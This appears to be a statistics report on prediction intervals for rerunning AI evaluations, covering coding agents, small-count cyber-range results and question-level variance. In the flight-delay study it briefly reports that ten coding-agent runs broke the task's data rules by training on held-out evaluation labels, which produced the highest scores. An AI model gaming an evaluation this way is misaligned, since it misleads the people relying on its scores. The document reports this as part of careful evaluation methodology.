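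Borrowing a standard deviation from other evaluations makes the interval too narrow when those evaluations vary less than the one in question. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, includes five runs for each of ten locally hosted models. The standard deviation of the score averaged 1.26 points across the models but reached 2.76 for Gemma 4 26B. An interval for that model based on the average would be less than half as wide as one based on its own runs. Some of the difference may be estimation error, since five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

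A pilot avoids relying on other models. The evaluator makes a modest number of runs, calculates s, and works out the total number of runs, N, that a target half-width h requires:

N = 2 (t · s / h)²

The evaluator then completes exactly that many runs, including the pilot, and calculates the final interval with the pilot's s and t. For normal scores this keeps the coverage at 95%, because the evaluator doesn't re-estimate s after each run and stop when it happens to be low. If s is 1 point and the target is half a point, a pilot of ten runs leads to a total of 41, and a pilot of five to a total of 62. With σ known, 31 would be enough. A very small pilot therefore usually increases the total number of runs, and on a short benchmark its runs may still all get the same score, which makes s zero.

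### The spread of scores for coding agents

Scores can vary more for agents, which take many steps, than for models giving one-word answers to the compass questions, even when the agent benchmark has several hundred tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks that each require an agent to fix a reported problem in a software project. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and return the results) and two temperature settings. Ten runs of each of the twelve configurations produced 60,000 trajectories, each a complete record of one attempt at one task.

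The best and worst of the ten runs in each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Across all twelve configurations, the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The abstract reports standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, but only three of the six configurations at that temperature exceeded 1.5.

The standard deviation of the agents' scores was no lower at temperature zero than at the recommended setting in any of the six pairs of model and scaffold. The trajectories suggest this is because runs still diverge very early in a long attempt. For the model DeepSWE-preview on one scaffold, two runs typically diverged at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature zero. In one case, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. In one run, the agent went on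 to search a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on the other scaffold at temperature 1, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs. A single new run should fall between 30.8% and 38.0%, and the average of ten new runs between 32.9% and 35.9%. If the original result had come from three runs with the same standard deviation, the interval's half-width would be 7.5 points for one new run and 5.3 points for the average of three.

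The formula assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, which is unsafe for a single task with a few attempts but more plausible for a score that combines 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran a standard normality test, and 11 of their 12 sets of runs passed. This is only weak evidence for the assumption, because ten scores are too few for such a test to detect moderate departures from normality.

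Many published SWE-bench results come from a single run, so s can't be calculated from them. Combining the twelve variances gives a pooled standard deviation of about 1.4 points with 108 degrees of freedom. If that spread applies to another agent, its single published score and a single rerun should agree within about 3.8 points. The pooled value suits agents like those in the study, which solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks. For an agent that solves 95%, s can be at most about 1 point if random variation is independent across tasks, so ±3.8 would be too wide.

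Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs per agent would detect a real improvement 80% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 2-point improvement needs about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement needs 36. They treat the standard deviation as known, which matters little with 36 runs but a great deal with only a few. By their calculation, two runs per agent are enough to detect a 5-point improvement, but this holds only if the standard deviation is already known from other data. If the 1.5 points were instead estimated from those two runs, the interval would be ±19 points.

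### Fifty-two runs of the same agent

In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (September 2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated a single task far more times. They asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts whether an American airline flight will leave late, and scored each resulting program on a million flights the agents never saw. The score is the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148. Three agents worked with two models each, and each of the six pairings ran 52 times with the same data, prompt and computing budget.

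The median pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. Almost all of this spread arose because the agents wrote different programs, and very little came from the scoring. Retraining a delivered program from scratch changed its AUC by no more than about 0.0002 in the cases the researchers checked.

For the median pairing, the prediction interval for one new run is about ±0.022, more than twice the gap between the best and worst pairings. For the average of another 52 runs, it is ±0.004. The original 52 runs give a precise estimate of the average, but they narrow the interval for a single run only a little compared with ten runs, from a half-width of 2.37 standard deviations to 2.03.

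The spread also depended on which runs were counted. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka excluded the ten runs, out of 312, that broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on labelled data reserved for evaluation. These ten included the seven highest scores. Including them raises the median standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133, which would widen the intervals by about a quarter. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to apply the same exclusions.

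Scores can vary far more when a language model does the grading. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The agent contributed to this variation, and so did the grader, which wrote new criteria for each task in every run.

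The next table applies the formula to all four evaluations. For the flight-delay task, a point is one hundredth of AUC.

| Evaluation | Runs (n) | s (points) | Half-width for one new run | Half-width for a rerun of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HEPToolBench 1.2*, average of ten models | 5 | 1.26 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, median configuration (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 10 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
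| LiveMCPBench (*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*) | 23 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 3.3 |
| Flight-delay task, median pairing (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka) | 52 | 1.07 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

### How many runs a ranking needs

Some evaluators repeat runs to rank models rather than to predict a score. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times each on 105 mathematics problems, in two languages and with two styles of prompt. In 10 of the 12 single-run rankings, at least one pair of models was ordered differently than in the ranking based on all three runs. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals, so the paper recommends two runs as an economical default. This comparison makes small numbers of runs look more reliable than they are, because the three-run ranking used as the reference includes the runs being tested.

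Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared small samples with the averages of about 50 runs. When they drew three runs from each of two pairings that used the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. The two studies differ mainly in the gaps between competitors. Most of the eight models in the mathematics study were well separated, while the coding agents were less than one standard deviation apart.

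To compare two averages, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka approximate the number of runs each side needs to detect a true gap 80% of the time as 16 s²/gap². A gap as large as s requires 16 runs per side, and a gap half that size requires 64. Detecting the largest difference they observed between agents would require 39 runs per side on one model and 113 on a related model.

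## Intervals for a handful of successes and failures

The formulas so far use the scores of whole runs, each an average over many questions. Some evaluations instead consist of one long task, and each attempt either succeeds or fails. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts.

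Such tests have few trials because each one takes a long time. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and gave several older models only five attempts at that budget. On a harder range that AISI described in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that rate, a hundred attempts would cost about $43,000 and take roughly six months if run one after another.

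### Where the normal approximation fails

Let x be the number of successes in the n original trials, and p = x/n the observed success rate. A single trial scores 1 or 0, so its variance is p(1 − p). Putting this in place of σ² in the earlier formula gives a 95% prediction interval for the success rate in m new trials:

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m))

For 3 successes in 10 and a rerun of ten, the formula gives 0.30 ± 0.40, or from −1 to 7 successes. The negative end is impossible, but a reader can cut the interval off at zero. The problem is more serious after 0 successes in 10, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the formula predicts exactly 0 successes again, with no margin. Yet a model that succeeds on 20% of attempts will fail all ten attempts 11% of the time. The same problem occurs after 10 successes in 10.

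This happens often when success rates are low. If the true rate is 5%, a ten-trial evaluation has a 60% chance of producing no successes, and the interval will then miss every rerun with at least one. Averaged over all possible original results, the nominal 95% interval contains the rerun's count only 76% of the time. The review *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) traces the formula to a 1982 proposal by Nelson and cites two later numerical studies that found poor coverage even for large samples.

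The t multiplier from the previous section doesn't fix the formula. After 3 successes of 10, it widens the interval to between −1.9 and 7.9 successes. After 0 of 10, the standard deviation is still zero, so the interval still has zero width.

### Simulations of small evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make the same complaint about confidence intervals in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. They accept CLT-based intervals for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argue that these intervals usually understate the uncertainty badly on small benchmarks. Their examples include a 20-question tool-use benchmark and a 15-question mathematics competition, where some models got everything right or everything wrong and the error bars had zero width.

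They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 evaluations at each rate, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% CLT interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%.

Part of the shortfall follows from this set-up. When true rates are spread evenly, every count from 0 to n is equally likely. With ten questions, two of the eleven possible counts (0 and 10) give an interval of zero width, so coverage can't exceed 9/11, or 82%. With three questions, the limit is 50%.

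Two alternatives did well in the simulation, Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval. Wilson's interval, a formula from 1927, moves the centre away from the ends of the scale. After 0 successes in 10, it puts the true rate between 0 and 28%. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely. It had an advantage in the simulation because the true rates were drawn from that same distribution, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true rates from other distributions. The Bayesian intervals became too wide, but this effect faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew, and their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the CLT intervals.

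They set no sample size above which the CLT is safe, because that depends on the case. They argue on practical grounds that the better methods are about as easy to use and do no worse on large samples. All of this concerns confidence intervals for the model's true success rate, not prediction intervals.

### Predicting the next count

The Bayesian calculation extends naturally to a future count. It begins with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate is before anyone sees the data. The usual choice is a beta distribution, whose density at a rate p is proportional to

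p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The numbers a and b set the prior's shape. Setting both to 1 makes all rates equally likely, while setting both to ½ gives somewhat more weight to rates near 0 and 1. Statisticians call the second choice the Jeffreys prior. One argument for it is that it leads to the same conclusions whether one works with the success rate or another scale, such as the odds.

A particular sequence of x successes and n − x failures has probability p^x (1 − p)^(n − x). Multiplying the prior by this probability updates it to another beta distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + n − x in place of b. The prior therefore acts like a few extra results. After 3 successes in 10, the Jeffreys prior gives a beta distribution with parameters 3.5 and 7.5.

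The last step is to average the chance of each future count over all the success rates that remain plausible. The result is the beta-binomial distribution. The probability of y successes in m new trials is

P(y) = C(m, y) · B(a + x + y, b + n − x + m − y) / B(a + x, b + n − x)

where C(m, y) is the number of ways to choose which y of the m trials succeed, and B is the beta function, available in any statistics package.

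You can work out the same numbers by hand, one trial at a time. The chance that the next attempt fails is 7.5/(3.5 + 7.5), or 7.5/11. If it does fail, the failure count rises by one and the chance of another failure becomes 8.5/12. The chance of ten failures in a row is therefore 7.5/11 × 8.5/12 × … × 16.5/20, which is 6.8%. If the success rate were known to be exactly 30%, the chance would be only 2.8%.

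The table gives the probability of each count in ten new attempts.

| Successes in the next ten | True rate known to be 30% | After 3 of 10 (Jeffreys prior) | After 30 of 100 (Jeffreys prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 14.5% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 18.9% | 22.8% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 19.1% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 16.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 11.6% | 10.7% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 7.1% | 4.2% |
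| 7 | 0.9% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 8 or more | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

A 95% prediction interval leaves out at most 2.5% of the probability at each end. After 3 successes in 10 trials, it runs from 0 to 7 successes, which excludes very little. Its actual probability is 97.9% because counts are whole numbers, and excluding 7 as well would leave out 5.8% at the top.

As with whole-run scores, a larger original run barely narrows the interval for a small rerun. After 30 successes in 100 attempts, the prediction interval for ten new attempts is 0 to 6 successes. For 100 new attempts, it is 18 to 43, and the chance of 60 or more successes is below one in 10,000. The normal approximation gives 17 to 43 for the same 100 attempts, so the choice of method hardly matters with this many attempts and a success rate well away from 0 and 1.

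### No successes, or no failures

After 0 successes in 10 attempts, the Jeffreys prior gives a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 10.5 for the success rate. The chance of another 0 in 10 is 71%, and the 95% prediction interval runs from 0 to 3 successes. So if a developer reports that a model never completed a dangerous task in ten attempts, and an outsider then sees it succeed three times in ten, the two results are still barely compatible.

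With the same prior, the chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts is 50% after no successes in 3 attempts, 29% after none in 10 and 13% after none in 30. Readers can therefore predict very little from a statement that a model "failed every time" unless the tester also gives the number of attempts.

The same calculation applies when every attempt succeeds. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a better-protected network with no deliberately planted attack route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra finished it in 11 of 11; an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth attempt short. With the Jeffreys prior, the prediction interval for another 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra is 9 to 12 successes, and the chance of another perfect result is 71%.

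That prediction applies only to the version of the range used in the evaluation. A configuration error in that version gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, and the institute plans to correct it in later versions.

### How much the prior matters

With only ten trials, the prior can noticeably affect the interval. The next table compares the Jeffreys prior with a uniform prior and a much stronger prior with a = b = 10, which is equivalent to 20 earlier attempts, half of them successful. Bowyer and colleagues used the same distribution in their tests of mismatched priors.

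| Prior | Range after 3 of 10 | Chance of 6 or more after 3 of 10 | Range after 0 of 10 | Chance of at least 1 after 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys (a = b = ½) | 0 to 7 | 13% | 0 to 3 | 29% |
| Uniform (a = b = 1) | 0 to 7 | 14% | 0 to 4 | 48% |
| Concentrated near one half (a = b = 10) | 1 to 8 | 26% | 0 to 7 | 97% |

The Jeffreys and uniform priors agree closely after 3 successes in 10, but they differ considerably after 0 in 10, because even half an imaginary success is a large addition when there are no real ones. The strong prior almost outweighs ten real failures. Making a and b very small does not help either, because the prediction after 0 in 10 then approaches certainty that the reproduction will also have no successes, which was the original problem.

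More data removes most of the difference between the priors. After 30 successes in 100 attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 30.2% under the Jeffreys prior, 30.4% under the uniform prior and 33.3% under the strong prior.

A tester could build a prior from earlier models' results on the same task. This can narrow the interval, but Bowyer and colleagues warn that the choice may be arbitrary and introduce bias. The risk is greater in a dispute over a published result, because the developer and the critic could each pick a prior that suits them. It would be better to fix a weak prior before the rerun, and to report a second one if it changes the conclusion.

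### Intervals without a prior

Frequentist methods avoid the choice of prior. The review describes one that Thatcher proposed in 1964, based on the total number of successes in both evaluations. Suppose the original had 3 successes in 10 attempts and the rerun has 6 in 10. If the success rate is unchanged, the nine successes are scattered at random over the 20 attempts, and the chance that three or fewer land in the first ten is 18%. This calculation needs no estimate of the success rate. The interval includes every rerun count for which the chance of three or fewer successes in the first ten and the chance of three or more are both above 2.5%. For a rerun count of 8, the chance of three or fewer is 3.5%, so 8 is included. For 9 it is 1.0%, so the interval is 0 to 8.

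Thatcher's method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are often wider than necessary. Krishnamoorthy and Peng (2011) keep the normal approximation but estimate p from the original and future counts together, and they replace an observed 0 with ½. Their interval no longer collapses to zero width, because any future success raises the estimate of p.

| Method | Successes predicted in ten, after 3 of 10 | Successes predicted in ten, after 0 of 10 |
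|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 7 | 0 only |
| Binomial distribution at the observed rate | 0 to 6 | 0 only |
| Thatcher | 0 to 8 | 0 to 4 |
| Krishnamoorthy and Peng | 0 to 7 | 0 to 4 |
| Beta-binomial, Jeffreys prior | 0 to 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Beta-binomial, uniform prior | 0 to 7 | 0 to 4 |

The second row treats the observed rate as the true rate. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* omits this approach from its list for counts because it works only when the rerun is much smaller than the original. The sound methods give ranges that differ by at most one success, so a reader who gets a very different range has probably made a mistake.

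The Bayesian intervals also have good frequentist coverage. *Prior-free probabilistic prediction of future observations* (2014) tested upper 95% limits for a rerun of 100 trials after an original run of 100. The limits from the Jeffreys prior and from two methods that use no prior all covered slightly more than 95% of future counts over the whole range of success rates. Coverage exceeded 95% because counts are whole numbers. *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (2021) gives a more general method, which derives intervals from how well a shared success rate explains both counts. With a correction for whole numbers, the coverage of these intervals matched that of a good specialised method.

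### Did Claude Mythos Preview improve between April and May 2026?

In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the checkpoint solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as in April.

Six successes is within the prediction interval of 0 to 7. If the model's true success rate had not changed, the chance of six or more would be about 13% under the beta-binomial distribution with a Jeffreys prior. Someone who treated the April rate of 30% as exact would calculate 4.7% and might report a significant improvement. The 13% figure is higher only because it accounts for the uncertainty in a rate estimated from ten attempts.

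The counts don't show that nothing changed, either. If the newer checkpoint's true success rate were 60%, ten attempts would exceed the upper limit of 7 successes only 17% of the time. To compare two models, Bowyer and colleagues recommend calculating the probability that one has a higher true success rate than the other. With uniform priors for both checkpoints, the probability that the newer one is better is about 90%. This clearly favours an improvement, but it leaves about a 10% chance that the newer checkpoint is no better, and it counts even a tiny gain as better.

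The institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The April checkpoint could not complete it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had succeeded. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, an unchanged model had about a 4% chance of three or more successes. Combining the two ranges with Fisher's method for independent tests gives a p-value of about 3% with the Jeffreys prior, or 10% with Thatcher's more cautious calculation. AISI had only these two ranges, so it could not have selected them for showing a gain. Together they are stronger evidence of an improvement than "The Last Ones" alone, but the evidence is still moderate.

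Partial progress could add information, because it distinguishes an attempt that stopped one step short from one that barely started, which a count of full solutions ignores. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from five attempts per model, groups the steps into nine milestones and treats progress along them as a continuous score. With either measure, the attempt is still the unit that repeats independently. Ten attempts don't amount to 320 trials, because the steps form a chain and an agent that gets stuck halfway loses all the later ones. A reader who had the step count of each attempt could apply the t formula from the previous section to the ten values. AISI's charts show the average at each level of token use, with a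 band from the worst attempt to the best.

The May post also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need. In February, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend. This supports the claim that cyber capability is rising from one generation of models to the next, but it doesn't compare the two Mythos checkpoints. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks can show little further improvement.

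Small counts are also used to rank models. The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both report that GPT-5.5 solved "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview in April. After scoring 2 of 10, the same model would score 3 or more in a rerun about 40% of the time, so the gap is almost no evidence of which model is better. However, AISI's May post reports 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, the same as Mythos Preview's April result.

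## Rerunning the same questions or new ones

The number of trials fully describes the size of an evaluation with a single task, but not the size of a benchmark with many questions. A score based on 495 trials may come from 495 questions attempted once each or from 99 questions attempted five times each. Both designs can predict a rerun on the same questions equally well, but in a typical case the design with 495 questions predicts a rerun on new questions about twice as precisely.

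### Variance within and between questions

Let pᵢ be the model's success rate on question i over unlimited attempts, and let p be the average of these rates. One attempt at question i scores 1 or 0 and has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The within-question variance, w, and the between-question variance, b, are

w = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the questions

b = average of (pᵢ − p)² over the questions

For right-or-wrong answers, w and b add up to p(1 − p), so a model that scores 50% has a total variance of 0.25. All of that variance is between questions if the model always solves half of them and never solves the rest, and all of it is within questions if the model has an even chance on each one. The share b/(w + b), called the intraclass correlation, equals the correlation between two attempts at the same question.

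Estimating w and b takes at least two attempts per question. If the model solves a question in a share p̂ of n attempts, the estimated variance for that question is p̂(1 − p̂) · n/(n − 1), and the average of these values across questions estimates w. To estimate b, the tester calculates the variance of the observed shares across questions and subtracts w/n, because chance alone makes the shares differ. Suppose the model has an even chance on every question and makes two attempts at each. It will solve about a quarter of the questions zero times, half once and a quarter twice. These shares have a variance of 1/8 even though the questions are equally hard, and subtracting w/n = 0.25/2 gives the correct value of b, which is zero.

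This correction is needed however many questions there are, because the same bias affects every question. Wang (2025) tested the correction in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, on comparisons between two models with five answers to each question of a mathematics benchmark. Without it, the estimated between-question variance of the difference between the models was still off by about 70% with 2,000 questions.

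### The two prediction intervals

In a same-question rerun, each run's score is the average of q independent trials, one per question, so its variance is w/q. The difference between the mean of n original runs and the mean of m new runs has a variance of

(w/q)(1/n + 1/m)

This is the earlier formula, σ²(1/n + 1/m), with w/q in place of σ². The between-question variance does not appear because both evaluations contain the same hard and easy questions.

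When the rerun uses q′ new questions from the same pool, the difficulty of the questions changes too. The observed share of successes on a randomly chosen question has a variance of b + w/n in the original and b + w/m in the rerun. The variance of the difference is therefore

(b + w/n)/q + (b + w/m)/q′

In each case, the half-width of the 95% prediction interval is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

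For example, if the mean score is 50% and the intraclass correlation is 0.744 (the median Zhou measured on a code-writing benchmark), then b is 0.186 and w is 0.064. The table gives the half-widths when the original and the rerun have the same design.

| Design of each evaluation (495 trials) | Rerun on the same questions | Rerun on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 99 questions, five attempts each | ±3.2 points | ±12.4 points |
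| 495 questions, one attempt each | ±3.2 points | ±6.2 points |

Pooling the trials treats all 495 as independent draws with variance p(1 − p), which gives ±6.2 points for every cell of the table. This interval is correct only for new questions with one attempt each. With 99 questions and five attempts each, it would contain only 67% of reruns on new questions. For reruns on the same questions, it is so wide that real changes can fall inside it. A gap of five points or more would occur by chance in only about one same-question rerun in 500, yet a five-point gap is well within the interval.

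Question-level results can also narrow the interval when there are few runs. In the earlier example of five runs on 100 questions, s was 2 points and the interval for another five runs was ±3.5 points, because five whole-run scores give only four degrees of freedom. The same runs contain five attempts at each of the 100 questions. If these attempts give w = 0.04, which corresponds to the same s, the multiplier falls from 2.78 to about 1.96 and the interval narrows to ±2.5 points. Wang notes that calculating the variance from whole-run scores is correct on average but less precise, because it doesn't use the fact that the model answers each question independently.

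The gain is smaller when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, because only questions with mixed results contribute to w. One of Zhou's models, Qwen-Turbo, had mixed results on 5 of 99 problems. In simulations based on that model, a nominal 95% confidence interval for the fixed set of problems contained the true average 91.3% of the time. For two models with more mixed results, the figure was about 94%.

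### Measurements on 99 programming problems

Zhou asked 16 models to solve the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a site for programming practice, and had the site's judge test the solutions. Each model made five attempts at each problem under each of two prompts, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. Five requests for one problem returned no response, so Zhou dropped that problem for every model. The summary figures are medians over 14 models, excluding two that had inconsistent settings.

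For the typical model, the pooled confidence interval was 1.96 times too wide for the same problems and 2.05 times too narrow for new ones. Both factors are close to what the intraclass correlation predicts. On average, the models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeating an attempt usually added little information about the problem.

Zhou reports w and b for each model. The next table uses the values from the more detailed prompt to calculate prediction intervals for another evaluation with 99 problems and five attempts at each.

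| Model | Score | w | b | Same problems | New problems | Pooled trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.0636 | 0.0900 | ±3.1 | ±8.9 | ±4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.0545 | 0.1883 | ±2.9 | ±12.4 | ±6.1 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.0111 | 0.2178 | ±1.3 | ±13.1 | ±5.9 |

Qwen-Turbo has the narrowest interval for the same problems and the widest for new ones. It is very consistent on each problem, so its score on a repeat of the same list is easy to predict, but that score depends heavily on which problems are chosen.

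Repetition reduces w/n but leaves b unchanged. Going from one attempt per problem to unlimited attempts therefore reduces the variance of a score, as an estimate for new problems, by a factor of at most

1 + w/b

The median factor was 1.34, which narrows a confidence interval by 14%. The largest was 1.71, for Gemini 3 Flash, which narrows it by 23%. In the illustrative case, unlimited attempts at each problem in both evaluations would reduce the prediction interval for new problems from ±13.9 to ±12.0 points. Doubling the number of problems in both evaluations, with one attempt per problem, would reduce it to ±9.8.

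More problems are not always the better purchase, since writing and checking one may cost far more than generating an answer. If a new problem costs c and one attempt costs g, Zhou shows that the most precise design for a fixed budget makes

√(wc / (bg))

attempts at each problem. With the typical values of w and b, five attempts are the best choice only when a problem costs roughly 70 to 90 times as much as an attempt. Zhou still recommends a pilot with two or three attempts per problem, because a single attempt can't separate w from b. The estimates from such a pilot are rough, but they show whether further repetition is worthwhile.

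These values of w and b apply to one benchmark at a fairly low temperature, and they can also depend on the prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, w was 0.042 with the detailed prompt and 0.021 with a minimal one, although the uncertainty ranges overlap and the score changed by only 1.4 points. A reader should therefore take w from the original evaluation where possible, rather than from a different benchmark or prompt.

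### How the balance differs between benchmarks

Wang calls the uncertainty from the choice of questions "data noise" and the uncertainty from the model's varying answers "prediction noise". The companion website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives typical standard errors for two coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, the total standard error is 2.2 points and the data noise is 1.8. Since the variances add, the prediction noise is √(2.2² − 1.8²), or about 1.3 points. This is close to the pooled run-to-run standard deviation of 1.4 points in the SWE-bench study by Bjarnason and colleagues, which used different agents. On SWE-bench Pro, with 731 tasks, the total is 1.6 and the data noise is 1.3, so the prediction noise is about 0.9.

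For one original run and one rerun, these figures give the following prediction intervals:

| Benchmark | Rerun on the same tasks | Rerun on as many new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | ±3.5 points | ±6.1 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | ±2.6 points | ±4.4 points |

Between-question variance makes up about two thirds of the total on both benchmarks, a little less than in Zhou's typical case.

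Wang's headline finding, that prediction noise typically exceeds data noise, applies to the difference between two models that answer the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so most of the data noise cancels in the subtraction. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical standard error of such a difference is 1.9 points, of which data noise contributes only 0.22. When an unchanged model repeats the same questions, the data noise cancels completely. The finding therefore doesn't mean that repeated attempts can replace new questions when the aim is to predict a score on a new set.

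Temperature can change which source of noise is larger. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about what short programs do, Wang found that prediction noise dominated comparisons between models at a temperature of 0.8, while data noise dominated at 0.2. Total noise was about the same at both temperatures. This fits Zhou's finding of a small within-question share at 0.3.

Wang also proposes a simple model of question difficulty that could help readers who have only a single score. In this model, success rates across questions are assumed to follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, so most are near 0 or 1. Under this assumption, w and b both equal p(1 − p)/2, and the run-to-run standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/(2q)), or about 71% of the upper limit given earlier. For a score of 72% on 100 questions, this gives 3.2 points instead of 4.5.

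On Zhou's benchmark, this rule would make the same-question interval about 1.4 times too wide for the typical model, which is still better than pooling. The rule can also make the interval too narrow. Wang notes that when a model does little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, its success rate hardly varies between questions, so the noise is closer to that of independent answers. The upper limit is safer in that case.

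### NIST's regression models

In February 2026, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which presents a statistical framework based on the distinction between accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy in general. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". They tested 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond.

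NIST's summary of the framework, *New Report*, compares ways of calculating confidence intervals. The simplest uses the standard error across questions from a single run, which gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Zhou similarly could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking once the target was performance on new problems.

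Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that treats the difficulty of each question as a random draw. In its common form, the model says that

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = ability − difficultyᵢ

where the difficulties follow a normal distribution. Fitting the equation to many models at once gives an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, and the fitted distribution of difficulties can be used to calculate w and b. In NIST's tests, the regression gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods did. The extra precision depends on more assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution, although the regression also offers some ways to check them.

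The score alone can't determine the interval, as one of NIST's examples shows. A group of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks questions about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the table task, their answers to each question were more consistent, but their success varied more between questions. For the same number of questions and attempts, the interval for rerunning the same questions should therefore be narrower on the table task. The interval for new questions should be wider on that task if there are several attempts per question.

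### When the new questions are not a random draw

The formula for new questions assumes that the original and new sets are random samples from one pool. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues argue in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that benchmark questions are generally not a random sample of anything, because the relevant distribution depends on how someone will use the model. Zhou's problems, for example, are the newest ones from a particular period. In NIST's tests, the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the models, so a new set with a larger share of chemistry would probably produce lower scores from an unchanged model. The interval does not account for such a shift. A tester can reduce the problem by giving the new set the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels as the original.

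Questions within a benchmark may also resemble one another. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, point out that standard methods assume independent prompts when this is often false. Wang's website warns that SWE-bench contains clusters of related questions and that correcting for them would widen its intervals. If questions come in groups of k and the success rates within a group have a correlation of r, the between-question part of the variance grows by a factor of

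1 + (k − 1)r

Suppose the 99 problems in the illustrative case consisted of 33 groups of three, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The factor would be 2, and the prediction interval for new problems would widen from ±12.4 to ±17.3 points. The interval for the same problems would not change.

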